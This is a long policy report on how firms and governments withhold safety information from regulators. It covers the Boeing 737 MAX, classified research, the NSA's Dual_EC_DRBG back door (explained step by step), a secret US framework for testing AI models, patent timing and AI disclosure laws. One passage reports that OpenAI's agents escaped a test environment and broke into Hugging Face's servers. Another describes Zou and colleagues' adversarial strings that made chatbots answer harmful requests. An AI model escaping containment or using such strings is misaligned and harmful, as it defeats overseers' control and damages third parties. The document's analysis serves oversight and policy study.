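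Boeing also admitted, in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the expansion of MCAS. Boeing had a financial motive, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. But a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots and the only person the government prosecuted. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes either.

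Boeing was legally allowed to withhold much of what it kept from the FAA. The committee acknowledges that no rule specifically required the company to share the simulator result or its engineers' concerns. Some of the people in charge could not have disclosed the facts because they did not know them. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign told the committee's staff he had been unaware that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

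The international panel puts more weight on fragmentation. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) has an accurate headline, but its statement that Boeing "withheld key information" is blunter than the panel's own language. The panel found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that information about it had gone to separate groups in pieces. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so no single one described the whole system. Boeing did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed, and that summary arrived too late to influence the design.

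A lack of expertise made it harder to put the fragments together. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some with limited experience. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The FAA also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Its guidance encouraged the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds, but the panel found no study to support that figure.

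### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA relied on about 1,500 people in a Boeing unit legally authorized to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Aviation authorities in most countries delegate this way, because manufacturers employ more specialists than a government can. The FAA initially let the Boeing unit approve about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. It handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for itself.

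These engineers were supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At least four of them knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not tell the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's procedures required engineers to try to resolve concerns inside the company first.

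The panel did not think that extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, provided that the FAA stayed closely involved. In 2021, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If that is right, the process could have left the FAA equally uninformed even with a more candid manufacturer.

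Delegation seems to explain more of what the FAA missed than concealment does. Concealment accounts for particular gaps, such as the broken alert and the misled training group. But the FAA could have kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, asked what happened if the sensor failed, and refused certification until it had an answer. The case therefore supports the premise that the firm held the facts, but only partly the premise that secrecy kept them from the regulator.

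Anyone with the right instruments could discover Volkswagen's excess emissions, because the cars emitted too much on nearly every drive. Outside measurement would have been much less useful for the 737 MAX, which flew normally when its sensors worked. Researchers could have recorded thousands of flights without seeing the flaw. To find it in advance, someone had to know that MCAS depended on one sensor, or think of simulating a false reading. The premise that a regulator has no substitute for the firm's information is therefore much stronger for rare failures than for harm that occurs in everyday use.

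It is harder to tell whether the FAA would have recognised the danger. The international panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. The FAA also knew about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. It sent pilots instructions in November 2018, and in December an internal analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

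### The law after the 737 MAX

The aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited its repeated activation. In its review of the changes, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues and its repeated commands second.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, so Boeing would have to report much of what it lawfully withheld. The FAA must approve each of the manufacturers' employees who exercises delegated powers and give them advisers inside the agency whom they can contact directly. It may not delegate certain decisions about critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

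The law cannot guarantee that the FAA's own checks are independent. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, during the process meant to establish that the aircraft was safe again.

The FAA still delegates inspection to manufacturers, and in some respects it is delegating more again. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. That November, after a new settlement with Boeing, a judge granted the government's request to dismiss the criminal case over the deception. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. These were for the FAA to update its rule on how manufacturers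 add new technology to an old design, and to document its approvals better in the group that evaluates pilot training.

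## Classified research and secret government testing

Government agencies also have information about dangerous technology that regulators would want, and they can withhold it more easily than companies can.

### Who may read a classified document

In the United States, most classification rests on presidential orders rather than a statute. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets the president, the vice president and officials they authorise classify information that the government owns or controls. The official must be able to describe how disclosure could damage national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, makes nuclear weapons designs secret from the moment someone produces them.

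To read classified research, a person needs a clearance, which an agency grants after a background investigation, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also need the information for official work, and someone who already has the information usually decides whether they do. A safety inspector with the highest clearance may therefore still be refused. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do.

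Leaking defence information can bring ten years in prison for each offence, compared with one year for leaking a trade secret. Classified information also stays formally classified after a newspaper prints it, whereas a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known. The government can impose secrecy on private work too, for example by ordering an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

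### Why governments keep risk assessments secret

Suppose a government study finds that 300 water plants use the same pump controller, and that one short message makes it fail. A regulator would need the study to get the controllers replaced, but an attacker could use it to shut down all 300 plants first. Publishing the study could therefore cause the failure it describes, whereas publishing a trade secret costs its owner money. The argument for secrecy is strongest when repairs will take years, and much weaker if the plants have already replaced the controllers or attackers know about the flaw.

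Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check the study. If it describes the controller incorrectly, the engineer who would have noticed the mistake may never see it. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment or to hide errors and violations of law, but outsiders can't easily tell when officials break this rule.

In 1948, an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The families obtained it about half a century later. It described maintenance failures, including missing heat shields, and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the Court, but a federal appeals court disagreed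 in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force could honestly have feared that details of the aircraft itself would help an enemy.

### The nuclear safety board and Order 140.1

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The Board can inspect and publish recommendations, but the Secretary of Energy may reject them, and the department largely regulates the safety of its own plants. The Board's influence therefore depends on what its staff can see, and they hold the necessary clearances.

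In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its officials and contractors dealt with the Board:

- They could withhold drafts and other documents that preceded a final decision.
- The order excluded facilities whose worst accident, by the department's own rating, would have only local effects.
- It defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the site's workers.
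- Officials were to speak to the Board "with one voice".

The Board held public hearings and objected that the order conflicted with the law, which entitled the Board to any information it considered necessary. The department replied that the order replaced an outdated manual, clarified responsibilities and would not stop the department from cooperating. But officials at the Pantex plant in Texas excluded the Board's staff from deliberations they had previously observed about the safety of work on nuclear explosives.

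Access to drafts matters because a final safety document may leave out an objection that someone raised and then dropped. One such objection was a Boeing engineer's question about what a single faulty sensor could do to MCAS.

In December 2019 Congress gave the Board a right to "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that its work covered workers' safety. The department issued a revised order in June 2020 that removed the most disputed limits. Later that year GAO found that the Board and the department still disagreed about access to deliberations. It recommended a written agreement, which the two signed in 2022.

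Clearances did not solve the Board's access problem, because the department withheld information for reasons other than classification. No known accident resulted from the order, so the case is better evidence of how an agency can limit what an inspector sees than of secrecy concealing a danger.

### A random-number standard from a secret agency

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers a computer uses for its keys can read its messages. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes technical standards for the US government, published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

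The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The possible back door works as follows:

1. The standard gives two public points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number, s.
2. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of one coordinate of the result. It multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.
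3. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. That person sees an output, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and recovers the point sQ.
4. Multiplying that point by e gives e(sQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output.

The NSA supplied the points, and NIST did not explain in the standard how the NSA had chosen them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described a possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST quickly advised against using it and removed it from the standard the following year.

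Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work in 2014 concluded that it had relied too heavily on the NSA. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could still ask for the NSA's advice but also judge and reject it. NIST revised its procedures accordingly, although the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew e, and classification could hide whether it did. But two outsiders had worked out the danger from the published standard. NIST could have removed that danger without learning what the NSA knew, either by choosing new points through a public random procedure or by dropping the method, which was slow anyway. The case therefore supports the premise that the decisive facts were secret, but counts against the premise that the public body had no adequate substitute for them.

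The flaw could also spread well beyond the NSA's targets. The security company RSA had made the method the default in a toolkit that other companies used to build their products. In 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that in 2012 the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own, which could have let them read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

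### The unpublished framework for testing AI

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a way to examine advanced AI models before release. They were to create a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

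The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to select for early access. Public release may come later still. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

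Developers had reason to doubt that cooperation was entirely voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that wants the framework published. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers cooperated because they expected to be worse off if they resisted.

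The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. An official told reporters that it was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials briefed selected companies and told them the White House would not publish the framework, Semafor reported. Even those companies largely relied on memory of what they had seen, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

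People at the briefings described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser as saying the framework was never going to be the right tool for advanced Chinese open models.

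### What companies, critics and defenders said

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of the company's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Others in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Supporters of stricter AI rules and opponents of regulation both criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared an arbitrary "de facto licensing regime". Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that testing is meant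 to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a hidden test cannot do this. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had political connections.

Five Democratic senators warned in a letter that customers who feared sudden restrictions on American models might switch to Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

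The fullest public defence came from a Semafor columnist, who accepted that secret testing does not inspire confidence but thought the review was mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. A government would want to keep that knowledge private because it would be valuable for attack and defence. He also argued that there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If so, publishing the framework would give an attacker little help. His argument supports secrecy for a test's findings much better than for the rules on who gets tested and what happens afterwards.

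The review may still find dangers that the government would otherwise miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner. The review could also fail if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short. Holding sensitive details about many models would also make federal computer systems an attractive target.

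### The refusal to release the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on 1 September. The government agreed to narrower terms for the request that month, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site.

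The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The framework itself takes up seven pages. A draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal basis, takes up another seven. The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. The government said that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security, and that it had drawn the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. The companies' commercial secrecy therefore also helps the government withhold the names of organisations with early access.

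The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the official had called it unclassified in August. He may have been wrong about some passages, or somebody may have classified the document later, which Obama's order permits in limited circumstances even after someone has requested it. A judge could examine the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

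Officials have also become less open about other AI tests. The Commerce Department's small testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

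In October Trump set up a task force under the director of national intelligence. The task force has 120 days to report on the federal government's role in overseeing AI. It will also examine how agencies learn about AI security breaches, according to Fakti.bg's *Белият дом създаде група за рисковете и бъдещето на ИИ*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports. Separately, AI companies signed a voluntary accord on outside auditors in September.

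### Who can see what

The framework lets part of the government see more, while leaving most other people with little information about what it finds:

| Group | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and the agencies working with it | Models that developers submit, and the classified test | Models that developers keep to themselves |
| Participating developers | Their own models, the framework as officials presented it, and any results officials share | The rest of the classified test |
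| Most legislators, other regulators and the public | The June order, developers' own statements and press reports | The framework, the test, the list of trusted partners and unpublished results |

The order lets officials share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to inform other regulators. The Treasury helped design the framework and could pass a warning to bank supervisors, but it is unclear whether it would do so routinely. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

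The test also measures only cyber capabilities. Before the order, Hatheway (2026) warned in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review led by intelligence agencies would neglect risks such as threats to privacy and the integrity of information. Even full access to the results might not help a bank supervisor find out whether 20 banks rely on the same model. De Mooy adds that testing models one at a time can miss failures that spread between AI agents working together. She also points out that businesses using Anthropic's models learned in June that a government decision could suddenly cut off a critical supplier.

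The Dual_EC_DRBG case is another reason for caution about letting an agency that breaks into foreign computers decide alone who should hear about a flaw, because the agency may benefit if the flaw stays unrepaired. The order reduces this problem by making the NSA one of several agencies in a new clearinghouse that coordinates repairs.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to improve the government's test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed reports. Protect Democracy argues that those evaluators cannot know whether the government's review tests for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered.

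### Inspectors, summaries and committees

Independent inspectors with clearances could check the test for mistakes without revealing it to attackers. GAO's auditors or an agency's inspector general could do this, since some already hold clearances. But the nuclear safety board's experience suggests that they would need a legal right of access to drafts and meetings as well as final reports. They would also need enough expertise to disagree with the NSA, expertise that NIST lacked.

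Unclassified summaries would inform many more people. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, annual statistics on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took, and a prompt notice whenever it restricts a model. Export controls on encryption offer a precedent, because officials published the key lengths that triggered the rules while keeping their assessment methods secret. If officials failed to report, De Mooy would require notice to Congress or an inspector general.

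One objection is that companies can exploit published rules. The five trading firms in the invented case could stay below a known reporting threshold, and Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass a known test. But the government could keep the exact tasks secret while disclosing that it tests whether models can break into industrial control systems. Statistics are harder to make anonymous, because if officials review only four models in a year, readers may guess which one they restricted. Readers also cannot judge from a summary whether the classified test was any good.

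Legislative committees can question officials in secret, and can withhold money or change the law if the answers are unsatisfactory. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which would let Congress see sensitive details while the public saw the general policy. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still seeking answers two months later. The senators' letter cannot compel an answer, but a majority in Congress could require such reports by statute.

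Committees have limited technical staff, and members who learn something alarming in secret may be unable to tell voters about it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government interpreted a surveillance law. He could not publicly describe the interpretation, which allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most Americans learned about it from Snowden's leaks two years later.

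## Patenting before publication

Scientists may keep even unclassified discoveries secret for a time so that they can patent them. A patent usually gives them exclusive rights for 20 years from filing in return for a published description of the invention, so most of the secrecy ends after they apply.

### The rules on timing

An invention must be new to qualify for a patent. If the inventor has already disclosed it to the public, the patent office can refuse the application, and a court can later cancel the patent. A conference talk can count as disclosure, as can a paper posted online before a journal has reviewed it. *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings* notes that the risk of losing patent rights can lead scientists to hide discoveries.

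In Europe, an inventor who describes an invention publicly before filing generally cannot get a valid patent on it. The few exceptions mainly cover breaches of confidence by other people. The United States lets inventors file up to a year after their own disclosure, but an inventor who wants patents in both places has to follow the European rule.

Inventors can get an early filing date in the United States with a provisional application, which the patent office neither examines nor publishes. They then have 12 months to file a full application. In the meantime they can publish whatever the provisional application describes without losing the right to patent it.

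Most patent offices publish applications 18 months after the earliest filing date. The United States used to publish them only when it granted a patent, but a 1999 law made 18 months the default from 29 November 2000 (Baruffaldi and Simeth, *Patents and knowledge diffusion*). *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of US patents from 1976 to 1996, found that the old rule kept major inventions secret longest because their applications took longest to process.

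American applicants can opt out of publication at 18 months by filing a non-publication request, provided they certify that they will not seek a patent in any country that publishes applications at 18 months. The office then publishes the application only if it grants the patent, so an abandoned application normally stays secret permanently.

### From discovery to first public reading

Suppose a laboratory discovers on 1 February 2024 that a common type of battery cell catches fire when charged quickly, and that a new coating prevents this. The laboratory decides to patent the coating, and its lawyers need four months to prepare a provisional application.

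| Date | Step | What the patent office publishes by default | What it publishes after a non-publication request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | Discovery | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 June 2024 | Provisional application | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 June 2025 | Full application | Nothing | Nothing |
| Early December 2025 | 18 months after the first filing | The application | Nothing |
| About October 2027 | Grant | The patent | The patent, for the first time |

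The grant date is based on an average wait. Squires (2026), the director of the US patent office, told Congress that in February 2026 applications took 27.9 months on average from filing to a final outcome. By default, the public first reads about the coating 22 months after the discovery, but a non-publication request delays that to 44 months. The provisional application accounts for a year of that 22-month difference, because the 18 months run from the provisional filing, while the average wait for a grant runs from the full one.

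The laboratory needs to stay silent for only the first four months to protect its patent. From 3 June 2024 it could safely publish a paper on everything in its provisional application. If it wanted only an American patent, it could have published on the day of the discovery and filed within a year. It might stay silent longer to keep ahead of competitors or to patent an improvement, but the novelty rule for the first patent would no longer require it to.

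The rule also does not stop the laboratory from warning a battery-safety regulator on 1 February, because a report to officials who must keep it confidential does not normally count as public disclosure.

### How often scientists delay

In 1997 Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most federal health research money. They asked whether the scientists had delayed publishing any results by more than six months in the previous three years, and why. About 20% of the more than 2,000 who replied said they had.

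Of the scientists who had delayed publication, 46% said they wanted time for a patent application, 31% wanted to protect their scientific lead, and 28% wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* also reports the 28% figure. Scientists could give more than one reason. Among all respondents, about 9% had delayed for a patent application and about 6% for each of the other two reasons.

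The smallest of these groups may matter most to a regulator, since a result is often undesired because it shows that a product works badly or does harm. *Industry-University Collaborations* gives the example of Boots Pharmaceuticals, which tried to prevent publication of a University of California study that found its thyroid drug Synthroid no more effective than generic versions, though the company did not need secrecy for a patent application.

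The survey is nearly 30 years old, covers one field, and counted a scientist who had delayed a single paper the same as one who had delayed them all. Most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only for a limited period, usually less than six months, to prepare patent applications and remove the sponsor's confidential information. Many patent delays today would therefore be too short for the survey to count.

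Later surveys suggest that competition between scientists is at least as important a reason for secrecy as patents. In a survey published in 2002, Campbell and colleagues asked American geneticists why they had withheld data behind published papers. Of those who had withheld data intentionally, 80% said supplying it took too much effort, and 53% wanted to protect their ability to publish further work. In *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, a much smaller survey, respondents mentioned pressure to patent as often as fear that a rival would publish first.

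Thursby and colleagues (2018) asked 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publication. In seven of the fields, most did. Those who did wanted feedback, credit and collaborators, and some hoped to deter others from working on the same problem. Beliefs about norms, competition and commercialisation accounted for about 70% of the differences between fields. The survey did not measure how long patenting alone delays a paper.

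### When patents came out sooner

The American law of 1999 let economists test whether earlier publication makes a difference. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. To separate its effects from those of other changes around 2000, they compared the American patents with "twin" European patents that the law did not affect.

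After the change, later patents cited American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly duplicating each other's research. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies also licensed inventions about ten months sooner.

Patent publication evidently gave people information that papers and conferences had not already disclosed. But the people in these studies were looking for technology to use or buy, whereas a regulator would have to read the same documents looking for hazards. Citations in later patents also do not show whether anyone noticed a hazard sooner.

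### Secrecy orders

Governments can also stop a patent application from becoming public. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the largest American use of this power, during the Second World War. The patent office ordered the inventors of about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25 filed, to keep them secret. In fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, more than half of applications became secret at the height of the war.

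The government lifted most of the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for years, but one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by inventions filed in the next few years and then faded, so the long-secret ideas were not permanently lost.

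Gross also found that when new technical words first appeared in the titles of secret patents, their use in books jumped only after the secrecy orders ended. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of DuPont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer. A regulator that relied on published sources would have missed these inventions, although officials from the military and other wartime agencies had read the applications to decide which to restrict.

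The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 let the US government continue to impose secrecy orders on inventions in peacetime. If a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold both publication and the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly violates an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

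The patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of official counts. It imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives the usual number of new orders as about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which fits the official count for 2020 but not for 2024. Even the 2024 count amounts to only about one order per 1,700 applications.

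FAS (2016) reports that most secrecy orders cover inventions the government helped to develop, and none of the 356 orders applied to a private inventor. The orders are closer to classification than to ordinary patenting because an official imposes the secrecy on national security grounds. FAS (2018) adds that the government has not released its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the hidden inventions involve a danger to the public.

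An inventor under the strictest type of secrecy order might need permission even to warn a civilian safety agency. The US patent office forwards requests for permission to the relevant defence agency for a decision, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office expects about 20 requests a year to disclose an invention or change an order.

### Does patenting help regulators more than it hinders them?

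Patenting arguably does regulators more good than harm. Without the prospect of a patent, the battery laboratory might have kept its coating as a trade secret for as long as it could. To get one, as *Expired patents* points out, it has to publish a description that should let other experts reproduce the invention. A regulator that cannot wait 18 months can use its ordinary powers to demand the unpublished data, and a pending application gives the laboratory no right to refuse. Patents also rarely describe hazards, so publishing them sooner would reveal few dangers.

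This is a strong argument against treating patenting as a major information barrier, but a less persuasive reason to rely on patents for warnings. An applicant has to explain how to make and use the coating, and might mention fires as the problem it solves, but need not report how many cells burned or which companies sell them. Gross notes that legal scholars doubt patents teach readers much, because lawyers have an incentive to draft them broadly and disclose as little as possible.

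A regulator may also not know that there is data to demand until it reads a published paper. If three laboratories found the same fault in a widely used cell and each delayed publishing until it had filed a patent application, neither the regulator nor the laboratories would learn from the literature that the fault was common. A delay of a few months could matter if millions of the cells went on sale in the meantime.

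Patent applications occasionally describe a systemic hazard. In January 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company, filed one that explained how someone could build a back door into the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number method, and how to prevent it. The international version became public in July 2006, weeks after NIST published its standard containing the method. NIST could have read the warning then, a year before the Microsoft researchers gave theirs, but it kept the method until 2014. Publishing the application before NIST issued the standard might have helped, though NIST's response to the later warnings gives little reason for confidence.

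Ordinary patenting obstructs regulators less than trade secrecy or classification does. A company can keep a trade secret indefinitely, and an agency can refuse classified information even to an inspector with a clearance. A patent applicant needs to avoid public disclosure only until filing, and can speak to a regulator in confidence before then. The delay in publication does the most harm when a regulator depends on published research and a dangerous product is spreading quickly.

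### Patents and embargoes at AI laboratories

Patenting can delay publication only briefly. Google filed a provisional application for the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, on 23 May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper online 20 days later. The patent office did not publish the application until November 2018, when the paper had been public for well over a year.

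Google has since become more reluctant to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules (as described in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

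DeepMind reportedly withheld research for competitive reasons. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that this included work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some papers may never appear, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Filing a patent application would not end this kind of embargo, because the company wants to protect its lead and reputation rather than its patent rights.

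The report relies on unnamed scientists, and nobody outside the company can count the papers it withheld. In *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz relays DeepMind's reply that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. That total isn't enough to reassure a regulator, because one withheld paper on a weakness shared by several companies' models could matter more than many papers on other subjects.

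AI companies do patent some of their work. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings between 2014 and 2023, more than a quarter of them from 2023. OpenAI holds patents and promised in 2024 to use them only defensively. But developers have good reasons to keep training methods secret instead, much as trading firms do with their strategies. A rival's product may show no visible evidence of the training method used, so a patent owner would struggle to prove infringement. The method may also be out of date before the patent office reaches a decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

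Companies can also release safety information late for reasons unrelated to patents. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as a public preview in 2025 and published a six-page model card, a summary of the model's properties and tests, three weeks later. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers complained that the card contained no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

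## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

When Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks late in 2025, no American law required it to publish one. California and New York have since passed laws that require some safety reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the European Union has begun to apply similar duties under its 2024 AI Act. These laws require developers to disclose some facts to the public and others only to officials, and they rely heavily on developers to recognise that the law applies to them.

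### Who needs which facts, and when

Information that is safe to give a regulator may be dangerous to publish, and the danger changes as a model develops from a plan into a product.

| Moment | Facts proposed for disclosure | Harm that publication could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, and how the company will protect the model from theft | Rivals learn the company's plans, and thieves learn where to look |
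| During internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model | Which systems staff use, what those systems can reach, and the results of risk tests | Rivals learn how far ahead the company is, and attackers learn which system to target |
| At release | Intended uses, test results, safeguards, and the part outside evaluators played | Detailed results may help someone get round the safeguards or build a weapon |
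| After an incident | The cause, the damage, and whether other models have the same flaw | Attackers copy the method before anyone has repaired the flaw |

The public has the strongest claim to information when a model is released, because that is when customers decide whether to rely on it. Information about training plans and internal systems is more useful to a regulator, and publishing it does more harm. Other developers most need to hear about incidents, so that they can check their own models for the same fault.

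In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They developed the strings on models that anyone can download, but many of the strings also worked on the closed models of several large companies. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. If they had told only one company, the others would have remained exposed to the same flaw.

The laws in California, New York and the EU do not generally require a developer to warn its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of large AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement is voluntary and does not cover developers outside the forum.

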